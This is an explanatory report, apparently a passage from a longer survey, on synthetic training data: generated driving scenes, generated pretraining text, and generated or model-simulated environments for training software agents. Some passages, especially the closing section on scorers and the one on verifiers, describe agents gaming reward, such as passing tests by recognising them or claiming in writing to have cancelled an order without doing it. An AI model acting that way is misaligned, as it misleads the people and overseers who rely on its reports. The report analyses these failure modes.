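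Seyam and colleagues therefore searched for situations in which each policy would crash. Generating video for one scene took about 1.4 hours on a graphics chip, and a search needed about sixty attempts, so they searched on an overhead map instead. A small network converted the map into the form that the policy's planning component normally receives from its cameras. The search then adjusted another car's acceleration and steering to cause a collision. A separate program looked for an escape route and rejected the 15% of cases that had none. MagicDriveV2, a video generator, then turned only the remaining scenes into camera footage.

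They trained each policy further on a mix of 50 such scenes and ordinary recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of real drives. They compared these 50 scenes with 50 made in other ways.

| Generated scenes added | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Near misses, with the recorded driver's path as the answer | 19.1% | 38.8% |
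| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Attacks designed against that policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

For SparseDrive, scripted scenes accounted for almost two thirds of the improvement. DiffusionDrive gained little from them, and when it trained on the scenes designed against SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by 6.7 points instead of 18.3. The choice of events clearly matters, but every set of scenes used the same video generator, so the table doesn't show whether a conventional simulator could have rendered them equally well.

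Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (*CriticalScenes*, 2026) edited recorded drives instead. They rebuilt 53 nuScenes scenes as 3D models in which each car is a separate object. They then moved one car onto a collision course, calculated an escape, and used a learned model to repair the resulting images. They trained two policies on 100 real scenes and 100 edited ones made from 39 of the recorded drives. The collision rate of one policy, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2% on NeuroNCAP.

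The second policy, UniAD, improved only modestly on that benchmark, although it had improved a lot in open-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the path a policy proposes with a reference path. In a closed-loop test such as NeuroNCAP, the policy's decisions move its car and so change what it sees next. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car.

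SparseDrive's improvement may not come entirely from the added training examples, because Theocharous and colleagues also gave the policy nine more paths to choose from, derived from the generated escapes. They used the version from the second of five passes through the training data because closed-loop performance peaked there and then declined. If they chose it using the same benchmark, the reported gain is somewhat inflated.

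The unmodified SparseDrive collided 28.0% of the time in one study and 52.7% in the other, on nominally the same benchmark. The two groups must have run the policy or the benchmark differently, and the gap between their baselines is as large as the bigger improvement, so only the comparisons within each study are very informative.

Both studies also trained their policies mainly on scenes with vehicles in the way or on a collision course, which are the situations NeuroNCAP tests. Their results are good evidence that generated examples can teach a policy to avoid a kind of collision its developers anticipated. *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) likewise reports more robust policies after training on collisions of chosen types. None of these results show that the policies would cope with a hazard their developers didn't anticipate, such as a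 mattress in the road.

### What can a generator learn from ten examples?

Suppose a fleet has recorded ten mattresses falling off lorries. A generator can move these events to another street, change the lorry's colour and add rain. If the correct response to a falling mattress doesn't depend on the street, the colour or the rain, the new scenes help the driving policy learn to ignore them.

The generator can't easily learn what makes a mattress fall, which may depend on straps, wind and how somebody loaded the lorry. Ten videos may not show any of these. If all ten falls happened on dry roads, the generator also has no example of a mattress falling on a wet one. It can generate a wet road from other recordings but still make the mattress slide as it did on a dry road. A policy may then learn to leave too little room.

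Whatever the ten examples leave out has to come from other data or written rules. In the two controlled planning tests, the dangerous events came mostly from rules. Seyam and colleagues used equations for how a car steers, a search for collisions and a geometric calculation of escapes, while Theocharous and colleagues used a path-planning algorithm. The learned models mainly supplied the appearance. This worked because fairly simple equations describe a car on a collision course.

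People's reactions are harder to simulate. Understanding AI gives the example of a police officer directing traffic. A generator can draw a convincing officer, but his reaction to a car that responds wrongly to his signal depends on what he thinks the car will do next. Recordings of officers directing attentive drivers contain little evidence about such reactions.

### How can a test full of rare events give a realistic crash rate?

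Generated scenes also don't show how often an event happens on real roads, because the generator will produce a thousand scenes with elephants if an engineer requests them. For testing, the engineer has to correct for this, and the standard method is *importance weighting*.

Let p(x) be the share of real driving that consists of situation x, q(x) its share of the test, and f(x) the probability that the policy crashes in it. The real crash rate is

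Σ p(x)f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The engineer can therefore test with any mixture q that includes every situation in which the policy might crash, then multiply each result by p(x)/q(x).

Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time. Suppose the share is exactly 0.03%, and a policy crashes in 2% of critical ten-second clips. An engineer who tests the policy on 10,000 clips drawn at their natural frequency would expect three critical clips and 0.06 crashes. The test would very likely record no crashes, so she makes half the clips critical instead.

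| | Ordinary clips | Critical clips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real driving, p | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| Share of the test, q | 50% | 50% |
| Weight, p/q | about 2 | 0.0006 |
| Clips tested | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 0 | 100 |
| Weighted crashes | 0 | 0.06 |

The unweighted crash rate is 1%, which is far too high to be realistic. The weighted rate is 6 per million clips. With 100 crashes, the sampling error is only about 10%. Collecting that many crashes at their natural frequency would take about 17 million clips.

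The engineer learns very little about ordinary driving from this test, however. With zero crashes in 5,000 clips, the true rate could still be as high as about 600 per million, a hundred times the estimate above. To rule that out, the engineer needs far more ordinary clips, which a fleet can supply from its enormous record of routine driving.

### Why does an error in p(x) matter more for testing than for training?

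If the true share of critical clips is 0.09%, the real crash rate is 18 per million, three times the engineer's estimate. Her test would still show 100 crashes in 5,000 critical clips. Using a million test clips would reduce the chance error to about 1%, but the threefold error would remain.

An error in p(x) can also make the wrong policy look safer. Suppose policy A crashes in 2% of dangerous cut-ins and 20% of encounters with mattresses, while policy B crashes in 3% and 5%. Cut-ins occur in 300 of every million clips. If mattresses occur in 10 of every million, A crashes 8 times per million clips and B crashes 9.5 times. If mattresses occur in 40, A crashes 14 times and B crashes 11 times.

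For an event that a fleet has recorded ten times, the estimated frequency is typically off by about a third. For events it has never recorded, the logs give only an upper limit. Crash statistics can help, but they also contain few examples of rare cases. Autonomous Vehicle International reports about one US crash every 535,000 miles, with 0.064% of crashes involving a tree. That is one tree crash every 836 million miles, so the expected number in Waymo's 270 million miles is about a third. Crash statistics also omit situations that could have led to a crash but didn't because the driver recovered, and p(x) has to include those too.

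A correct p(x) for a category is not enough to estimate crash rates if the generated scenes within it are unusually easy or hard. Seyam and colleagues searched for scenes that would make a particular policy fail. Their collision rate of 12.2% is useful for comparing policies, but converting it into crashes per mile would require knowing how often such scenes occur on real roads.

Realistic proportions matter less for training. The right response to a mattress is the same whether one falls every million kilometres or every ten million. If a policy can distinguish the situations it meets and is flexible enough to respond to each separately, q(x) affects how quickly it learns each response but not which response is best. So 50 scenes in unrealistic proportions can still help.

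Frequencies do matter when situations look alike at the moment of decision. Suppose one parked car in a thousand pulls out without warning on real roads, but half do in the generated scenes. A policy trained on those scenes may learn to brake for every parked car. Mixing in real recordings reduces this danger, and Seyam and colleagues report that their policies largely kept normal driving ability. Developers can also apply importance weights during training, but then they again need a good estimate of p(x).

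Waymo's 82% figure avoids much of this problem because it comes from road miles, in which each situation appears as often as the fleet meets it. Waymo says there is no substitute for such miles, though it has an interest in saying so because it has so many of them. Road miles are also a slow way to measure safety. By the estimate above, 270 million miles produced only about 185 injury-causing crashes, and earlier versions of the software drove many of those miles. To check a new version before it carries passengers, Waymo still has to rely heavily on simulation, and therefore on estimates of how often the simulated dangers occur.

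## Can generated text make up for a shortage of human text?

Developers of language models may run out of new human writing within a few years, but a language model can generate as much text as its owner will pay for. Whether that text is a good substitute depends partly on how the developer produces it. Suppose the training text includes a forum post by a cook whose pinto beans took one hour to cook after soaking and two hours without soaking.

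In *rephrasing*, a model rewrites the post, perhaps as an encyclopaedia entry or as a question and answer about cooking times. The facts stay the same, so any benefit must come from the change in form. The new version may be clearer and shorter, and the model being trained gets several wordings of the facts instead of repeats of the same sentences.

For *textbook-style text*, the developer gives a model a topic, such as cooking pulses, and asks for a chapter. The chapter may explain why soaking speeds up cooking, which the post didn't. That explanation may be wrong, and because it comes from the generator's training data, it adds little for a model already trained on the same sources.

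*Corpus expansion* generates many passages that connect the documents in a small collection. If another page says that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, a generated passage might add that a cook in the Andes should therefore allow more than an hour. Real networks often fail to make such connections unaided, though an ideal learner would. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) that a model trained on a sentence of the form "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A.

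A generator can also write problems with checkable answers, such as when to start the beans and the rice so that both are ready at seven. A program then rejects the wrong answers. The added value comes from this check and from the computing used to find answers that pass it.

### What does rephrasing add to web text?

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of training text. Some models learned from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages; some from generated text; and some from mixtures of the two. The generator, a model with 7 billion parameters, either rewrote web pages or wrote textbook chapters. The researchers measured how well each model predicted human text that was not in its training data.

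Training on rephrased pages alone worked no better than training on ordinary ones, and training on textbook chapters alone was clearly worse. Mixing them with web text worked better. With one third rephrased text and two thirds web text, models reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone, at least when there was a lot of data. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on one third textbook chapters overtook the web-only model after about 20 billion tokens, but one trained on two thirds textbook chapters stayed behind.

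The paper puts the best share of rephrased text at about 30%. Its detailed search tested shares of 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so this figure must be an interpolation, though it fits the good result at one third. For textbook chapters, the best share was often below 5% in the smaller tests and rose with scale. A high share of generated text worked less well with larger models than with larger datasets. This is discouraging for developers of the biggest models, but the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters.

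The web pages were unfiltered, and the generator had instructions to write clear, well-structured English. Careful filtering might therefore have achieved some of the same speed-up. The study shows that generated text can speed up training, but the models never ran out of fresh web pages, so it doesn't test whether generated text can replace human text that has run out.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data-curation company DatologyAI, directly tested the effect of a shortage of human text. The company trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, usually half human text and half generated, and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks.

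| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion human tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different human tokens | 46.2% |
| Human text and generated continuations of it | 46.2% |
| Human text and generated summaries of it | about 47% |
| Human text and textbook-style text | about 47% |
| Human text and rephrased low-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Human text and rephrasings of the same text | 49.2% |
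| Human text and the company's full set of methods | 50.4% |

Doubling the human text raised the score by only 0.7 points, so a shortage of text was hardly limiting the score in this test, although the company says its best method breaks through the "data wall". Rephrasing the same pages raised the score by 3.7 points, and most of that gain must come from something other than making up for missing pages.

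One possible source is density, since plain summaries did about as well as textbook-style text from a much larger generator. Another is format, since the benchmarks are mostly questions and the company estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational. But adding more conversational web text helped only modestly. The generator's own knowledge may also have contributed. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges that the model writing the continuations had seen far more than 20 billion tokens. The same is true of the rephrasing models.

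In a larger test, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens scored 63.7% when 40% of the text was generated, against 56.6% when all of it was human. With the mixture, the model matched the final score for human text after 23 billion tokens. But DatologyAI had made its generated text from carefully selected pages, whereas the human text had received little curation, so part of the gain came from the selection. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells this service.

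### Is the gain only distillation?

*Distillation* means training one model on another's output so that it picks up some of what the other has learned. This helps a company that wants a good small model. A developer whose model is already the best has no stronger model to learn from, so gains that come only from distillation can't relieve a data shortage at the frontier. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) summarises earlier findings that text from a stronger teacher model can be up to seven times as effective as real data, but the student model's performance soon levels off at the teacher's level.

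In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 164,000 web documents, a total of 200 million tokens. After they tuned how often to repeat the text, the model's loss on unseen web text was 3.55. They then used Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on far more text, to rephrase every document 32 times. With the rephrased text, the loss fell to 3.41. They estimate that reaching this loss without it would have taken 1.48 times as much human text.

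Rephrased documents averaged 708 tokens, so the generator produced about 3.7 billion tokens to match the benefit of another 96 million human-written tokens, or nearly 40 generated tokens for each human-written one. The generated text helped more when it was part of a longer document. Joining all the rephrasings of a document to the original raised the factor from 1.48 to 1.64. Splitting the document into 33 pieces and inserting generated explanations of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80 with fewer generated tokens.

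The best mixtures drew between 75% and 90% of their training text from the generated stream, which also contained copies of the originals. This is far above the 30% in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, probably because Kim's models had no fresh human text left. They were already training on the same 200 million tokens 16 to 32 times. The right share of generated text therefore depends on whether the alternative is fresh human text or more repetition.

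The factors of 1.48 to 1.80 would be amplification factors if the generator had learned only from those 200 million tokens. It had learned from other data too, so they may largely measure distillation. Kim and colleagues give several reasons to think otherwise. One is that a student five times larger gained more from the generated text, whereas under distillation a student closer to its teacher should have less to learn from it. But the larger student still had only 1.5 billion parameters and the same small collection of text, so it remained far behind the generator.

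Better evidence comes from an earlier study that they cite, in which Llama 3.1 8B had little data to learn from but improved at a factual task by training on its own rephrasings, without a stronger teacher. Comparisons of generators of different sizes point the same way. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that an 8-billion-parameter generator produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better, and was worse at encyclopaedia-style rephrasing. If students mainly absorbed the generator's knowledge, the largest generator should have produced the best text. Rephrasing seems to need only a moderately capable model, which any frontier developer already has.

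According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 report using rephrased text or benefiting from it. Those reports make more sense if rephrasing helps even without a stronger teacher. But even an 8-billion-parameter generator has learned many facts that are missing from a student's 200 million training tokens. To rule out distillation, a study has to restrict the generator's training data.

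### What if the generator has read only the same text?

Yang and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of web documents. They then found pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a paper describing a type of neural network and a program implementing it, and trained the model to write the second document when given the first. They used this model to generate new documents from randomly chosen documents in the collection. Finally, they trained a model from scratch on both the human and generated documents.

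They compared it with a model trained only on repeats of the human text and with one trained on a much larger set of human text. All three trained on the same number of tokens. The scores are averages over six question-answering tests.

| | 10 billion human tokens, 200 billion tokens of training | 50 billion human tokens, 1 trillion tokens of training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the human text | 47.7 | 55.4 |
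| Adding generated text | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Having more human text | 53.2 | 57.1 |
| Generated share of training | 37.5% | 12.5% |

In the smaller test, generated text provided 42% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much human text, but it was probably worth much less than 42% of the missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues had found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, so a model trained on 50 billion human tokens would probably have scored nearly as well as one trained on 200 billion. If the score rises with the logarithm of the amount of text between 10 and 50 billion tokens, 42% of the improvement corresponds to about 20 billion tokens, which gives a rough amplification factor of 2.

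Generated text also provided nearly half of the possible improvement in the larger experiment, but the evidence there is weaker. The "more human text" model had only 482 billion different tokens and had to read them about twice, though Yang and colleagues found in a smaller check that this repetition made almost no difference. Generated text appeared to help more than additional human text on two of the six tests, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point are mostly noise. On predicting unseen web text, generated text provided about half of the possible improvement in the smaller experiment but only about a sixth in the larger one.

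Some outside knowledge also leaked into the experiment through a model, trained on other text, that picked the pairs of related documents. It can't have been much, because the model was used only to determine whether two documents were related. The comparison used equal numbers of training tokens but didn't count the computing needed to generate the new documents, which is reasonable if text is scarcer than computing.

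This is the strongest evidence that generated text can help without a better teacher. It doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the connections between documents were already in the collection. Ordinary training treats each document separately and misses many of these connections. The generator had to learn them to write the second document from the first, and its output made them explicit.

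The generated text was less reliable than human text. One forum post on coffeehouses in San Diego complained that Café Lestat had good beans but average baristas. A document generated from that post called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller test and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of the human documents. The models still answered questions better on average, but they may be unreliable on details like these.

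*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses no human text. A generator writes computer programs, and a second model learns to predict the bytes they output. The generator earns a reward for programs near the limit of what the learner can currently handle. With more computing, the learner's predictions on real datasets improve steadily, although it has never trained on any of them. Since the programs contain no facts about the world, the learner must be picking up general kinds of pattern. Training on such programs could make later training on human text more efficient, but it could not teach a model facts such as how long to soak beans.

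### Why does the same text help one model and not another?

Most of these studies trained their student models from scratch. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* that results can differ when a developer continues training a finished model. They had several models write about 5 million tokens each with no prompt, starting only from the marker that opens a text. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each batch separately.

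The model improved most when it trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model in the same series, came second. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently, helped less. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model from another company, helped least and often did harm. A LLaMA model gained no more from the Qwen text than from its own text, so the Qwen text wasn't simply better.

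Alemohammad and colleagues tested two simple explanations for why some text is useful for training, and their results supported neither. The first was that useful text resembles the test questions, but the student model improved equally on school mathematics whether it trained on the more similar passages or the less similar ones. The second was that the student model assigns useful text a high probability, but two batches with almost equal probabilities had opposite effects.

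They suggest instead that such training brings out abilities that a model acquired earlier but doesn't fully use, and that this works only if the text suits the way the model has learned to represent language. They didn't measure this compatibility directly, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. It does fit the differences between students, since Qwen improved at reasoning, mathematics and code, while LLaMA improved only on multiple-choice tests of comprehension. The gains don't seem to come from rehearsing memorised text either. When another model, Pythia-6.9B, trained on its own output, the number of memorised passages the researchers could extract fell from about 540 to 34, while its benchmark scores rose slightly.

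A frontier developer could use this method, because a model's own output is the best source. But the method can't supply what the model never learned, and some of the gains were temporary. Qwen's score on school mathematics, for example, rose sharply and then fell back towards its starting point. Someone has to test the model to know when to stop, and those tests bring in information from outside the model.

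The results also come from small models and may not apply to training from scratch, where the student has no existing abilities to bring out. In most of the rephrasing studies, students trained from scratch gained from text that a separate, already trained model had written.

### Where can a verifier replace a teacher?

In mathematics and programming, a model can learn from its own correct solutions, without a stronger model, because a proof checker or a software test can identify them. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts yield about ten correct solutions. A model trained on those may succeed more often and go on to harder problems.

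This approach was producing strong results by 2024. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples, and methods that improve programming models with feedback on their own code. Li and colleagues add that AI systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with the help of formal checking. Ordinary web text can also supply the subject matter for synthetic data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns ordinary training documents into data for mathematical reasoning.

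Li and colleagues argue that a verdict of right or wrong can teach a model more than a reference solution. A model that copies a reference solution also learns its wording and layout, which don't matter. All correct solutions get the same verdict, so what the model learns from it carries over more easily to other problems. But if a program can pass its tests by recognising them and returning the expected numbers, a model may learn that trick before it learns to program. Verifiers are also limited to checking whether a proof is correct, and can't establish whether the theorem was worth proving.

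Bengio and colleagues say in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models can generate their own training data in mathematics, programming and formal reasoning, because the results can be verified, but that doing so in creative writing, strategic planning and scientific hypothesis generation risks model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues made much the same distinction earlier, and thought it unclear whether success in verifiable fields would extend to natural language.

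For ordinary prose, this line now looks too strict. Rephrased text improved language models even though no one checked it, probably because each passage stayed close to something a person had written. But the pretraining studies measured prediction error and how well models answered mostly factual or multiple-choice questions. They didn't test whether the models wrote better stories, made better plans or proposed better experiments. Rephrasing also keeps the argument of the original, so many versions of a mediocre business plan are unlikely to teach a model to write a good one.

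Strategies and scientific hypotheses can be tested, but the tests are slow and expensive. A company may learn after five years that its plan failed, without learning whether the plan was bad or the company was unlucky. A laboratory can't test a million hypotheses overnight.

Bengio and colleagues note that researchers are therefore exploring separate verifier models, which learn to judge work that no program can check. There is still little evidence that training on their verdicts improves judgement. Li and colleagues cite a system from Anthropic as an example of a judge that stays fixed. In that system, an evaluator judged the work of a separate generator, and the results were much better than when one model did both. But the system used the verdicts to improve the work in progress, so its results don't show that a model trained on the accepted work would judge better itself.

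A generator trained on a fixed judge's selections also acquires the judge's faults, as in the analysis by Yi and colleagues. If an essay judge trained on people's ratings scores long essays above good ones, the generator will learn to write long essays, and further rounds of training will not correct this because the judge does not change.

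## Can language models stand in for the environments in which software agents train?

*Software agents* are language models that carry out tasks by using programs, such as a shop's order system, a web browser or a spreadsheet. A language model can learn to write from text alone, but an agent also has to learn what happens when it acts. Agents can imitate recordings of such work, but developers also train them by reinforcement learning, which requires an environment where the agents can practise.

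Such an environment has four parts. Suppose a shop wants an agent that can cancel orders.

- A starting state: a database in which a customer, Ana, has an unshipped order, number 1042, for three bags of pinto beans at a total of $12.
- Tools: the operations that the agent may use, such as looking up an order, cancelling it or refunding a card. Each has to return a response.
- A task: a message from Ana asking to cancel the beans and get her money back.
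- A scorer: a procedure that decides at the end whether the agent did the task, and so sets its reward.

Live systems are poor places to train agents, because an agent may have to repeat tasks thousands of times and a real shop can't be reset after every mistaken refund. Developers therefore build copies. For each one, they have to write the software, fill the database with believable records, think up tasks and work out how to score them. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent World Model* that two existing collections contain only three and five environments.

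### When did environments become scarce?

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in an online discussion that environments could hold back progress towards general intelligence. Training on chess had produced systems good only at chess, he said, and environments that reward broader abilities might be rare and hard to design. A commenter replied that researchers were not short of environments at the time. The lack of a simulator had never been the obstacle to solving Go, and researchers already had dozens of Atari games that no single agent had mastered. Ngo conceded that the case for a present shortage was much weaker, and said he was concerned about the coming decades.

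The commenter was probably right about 2020, when agents still failed at many of the games already available. Language models can now attempt a wide range of office and programming work, and each kind of work needs its own software, tasks and scorer. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a leading AI company could reasonably spend $1 billion on environments, enough for a million at $1,000 each. The computing needed to train on one hard programming task might cost between $10 and $1,000, so it could make sense to spend a similar amount on building the task. These are rough guesses, but they suggest much greater demand for new environments than when agents trained on Atari games.

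Money alone may not be enough to build these environments. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds them for several leading AI companies. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), he says that a lack of human experts severely limits this work. His company's environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. Designing the tasks requires people skilled at such attacks, and few are available to hire. He warns that companies that hurry will "just produce slop". McIntyre sells this expertise, so he has reason to stress its scarcity, but he also sees the shortage firsthand.

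Ngo had a different shortage in mind. He doubted that people would know which environments lead to general intelligence, while McIntyre's customers know what they want but can't obtain enough of it.

### What is the difference between writing an environment and playing one?

A language model can write an environment as a program, which then runs without the model. It can also act as the environment itself, reading each of the agent's actions and generating a response.

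Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments. For each, it took a kind of service, such as an online shop, and listed ten tasks users might want done. It then designed a database to support those tasks, filled it with records, and wrote the tools and a checking program for each task. When code failed to run, the system sent GPT-5 the error message and asked it to fix the code. The average environment had about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools, and a hundred environments cost about $57.

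In a shop written this way, when the agent looks up order 1042, the program reads it from the database. When the agent cancels the order, the program checks that it hasn't shipped, changes its status, adds three bags to the stock and records a $12 refund. If the agent looks up the order again, the program reads the same record and reports that it is cancelled. If the agent tries to cancel it again, the program returns an error. Every attempt at the task starts from the same database, and the same actions lead to the same results.

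The program can still be wrong. If GPT-5 left out the line that restores the stock, the stock will be wrong every time. Wang and colleagues had two other models inspect 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14.0% of the tasks impossible to complete, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible. In 2025, Redwood Research doubted that AI systems could soon build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. GPT-5's environments are cheap and mostly usable, but they have too many bugs to settle the question.

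If a model simulates the shop instead, there is no database. The model works from descriptions of the tools, the shop's rules, perhaps an example of a similar task, and the conversation so far. When the agent looks up order 1042, the model writes a plausible record in the right format. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline case in which an agent asked for a customer's details. The example task contained none, and the model made up a profile with a date of birth and a credit card.

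Invented details do no harm as long as they stay the same. But the model has to work out the state of the shop from the conversation at every turn, and it can make mistakes. The beans may cost $12 when the agent first looks them up and $15 when it issues the refund. After the cancellation, a list of Ana's orders may show the beans as on their way. An agent that checks its work would then find that a correct cancellation appears to have failed, and it might learn to cancel twice or to stop checking.

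The simulated facts can also differ between attempts at the same task, which matters when training compares those attempts. If the beans have already shipped in one attempt but not in another, the second may earn more reward only because its task was easier. Developers can reduce this problem by putting a detailed starting state in the model's instructions, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does for a model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals and phone apps.

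Using a language model as the environment saves developers from writing new code for each simulated shop and lets them request specific problems. For example, one set of instructions in *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a computer on which a large program should download normally and then fail to install because the disk is full.

### How faithfully can a model play an environment?

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a language model can learn to stand in for an environment. They recorded GPT-4o acting in four text environments and trained a model with 7 billion parameters to predict the environment's response to each action. The model learned from 40,000 recorded attempts in each of three rule-bound environments (household tasks, science experiments and text adventures) and 70,000 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Seven agents then did tasks inside the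 trained model, and the researchers replayed the agents' actions in the original environments.

| Environment | Responses predicted exactly | Success in the original environment | Success when replaying actions chosen inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
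| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

The model did well in worlds with a limited set of rules, although its exact score for TextWorld is lower, partly because several descriptions can fit the same situation. In WebShop it lost a third of the successes, mainly because it had to invent search results, and it can't infer a shop's stock from rules. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, GPT-4o's replayed success rose from 56% of its normal rate to nearly 100%. A developer could therefore use a real database for the searches and have the model simulate the rest.

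The model was also less reliable with agents that behaved unlike GPT-4o. In a smaller test on SciWorld, when the model was trained on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o, actions that the weaker GPT-4o-mini chose inside the model succeeded 49% as often as its actions in the real environment. When the same number of recordings came from four agents, the figure was 81%. This matters for training because a beginner agent makes mistakes that recordings of an expert don't contain.

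### Does practice in a played environment carry over?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, argue that a practice environment that is varied and responds sensibly to the agent's actions needn't be perfectly realistic. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to simulate three environments and determine whether the agent had succeeded. Their system, DreamGym, also generates new tasks based on those the agent completes only some of the time.

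They trained three agents with two reinforcement learning methods and tested them in the original environments. The figures below are averages over the six combinations.

| Where the agent practised | Real steps in its practice | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena (realistic websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
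| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

On WebShop, practice in DreamGym was nearly as good as practice in the real environment. On ALFWorld it was worse in all six combinations, so the paper's description of the two as on a par is too favourable. On WebArena it nearly doubled the success rate, though the agents still failed at most tasks. WebArena is slow and lacks a reliable way to reset, which makes it a poor place to practise, so a substitute should help most there.

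The zero in the table excludes the real recordings used to train DreamGym's model. Chen and colleagues found that about 10,000 recorded steps were enough for an agent to pass 50% on WebShop, so the total saving could still be large. But DreamGym's agents also trained on invented tasks, an advantage that has little to do with whether a model simulates the environment. When the researchers removed these tasks, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%. The agents in the original environment didn't have the invented tasks, and might also have improved with them.

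The last row is the most useful for a developer who has some access to the real environment. Practice in DreamGym followed by 5,000 real steps did at least as well on average as 80,000 real steps alone. However, the paper's main comparison doesn't include agents trained on only the 5,000 real steps, so it doesn't show how much those steps achieve without DreamGym.

Li, Inan and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no special training, to simulate office software and score the results. Their agent practised on single-application tasks, and they tested it in the real software on tasks that involve two or three applications.

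| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, then practice in the real software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then practice with o4-mini as the software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Judging by the scores in the paper, each level had about fifty tasks, so the advantage over the real software is only two or three tasks and could be luck. The researchers attribute it to the feedback on errors. The real software gave short, fixed messages, while o4-mini explained what was wrong, for example that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break, which gives an agent more to learn from.

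But o4-mini was also much better at the tasks than the agent, succeeding at 86.3% and 70.9% of them. Its explanations may have worked like a teacher's hints, which would make this partly distillation. A developer whose agent is already as good as any available model has no stronger model to learn from. Better error messages might still help that agent, and a programmer could add those to the real software.

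*Qwen-AgentWorld* also claims that practice in an environment simulated by a language model can beat practice in real environments alone. The Qwen team says its aim is to better control what agents practise, rather than to save money. For example, the model can return incomplete results so that an agent has to learn to ask for the rest. The model learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments, so it still depends heavily on real experience. It could make up for this if many agents later practise in it, including in software that the recordings don't cover.

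### Does practice in environments written as code work better?

Wang and colleagues trained agents of three sizes in 526 of their coded environments, and trained others on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the environment. They then tested all of them on three benchmarks unrelated to the training environments. The agents trained in coded environments did better in all nine comparisons. On BFCLv3, a test of using tools correctly, they averaged 66.9, against 58.6 for those trained with GPT-5 and 56.7 for untrained agents. The coded environments also ran faster, because a simulated environment needs a call to a large model at every step.

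GPT-5 had no training for its role, so a specialised model might have done better. Wang and colleagues also didn't train any agents in the benchmarks' own environments, so their results can't show how close coded environments come to real ones.

Much of the gain was on easy tasks. For the middle-sized agent, success on the BFCLv3 tasks that need the fewest tool calls rose from 53.6% to 80.3%, but on the hardest group it rose only from 43.9% to 45.0%. The agents may mainly have learned to call tools correctly, which is useful but not enough to manage a long task.

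Variety mattered a great deal. Agents that trained in only 10 environments got much worse on the benchmarks, probably because they adapted too closely to those 10. Agents improved when they trained in 100, and improved further with 526. An expert team that builds a handful of excellent environments may therefore still need many others, which cheap generated code could supply.

### Why is the scorer the weak point?

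An agent can exploit a scorer's mistakes, much as a robot's policy can exploit mistakes in a world model. Suppose a model scores the shop task by reading the transcript. An agent may earn the reward by cancelling Ana's order, or just by writing that it has. Li, Sun and Deng argue that a learner tends to learn the simplest pattern that earns reward, and writing a sentence is much simpler than using the order system.

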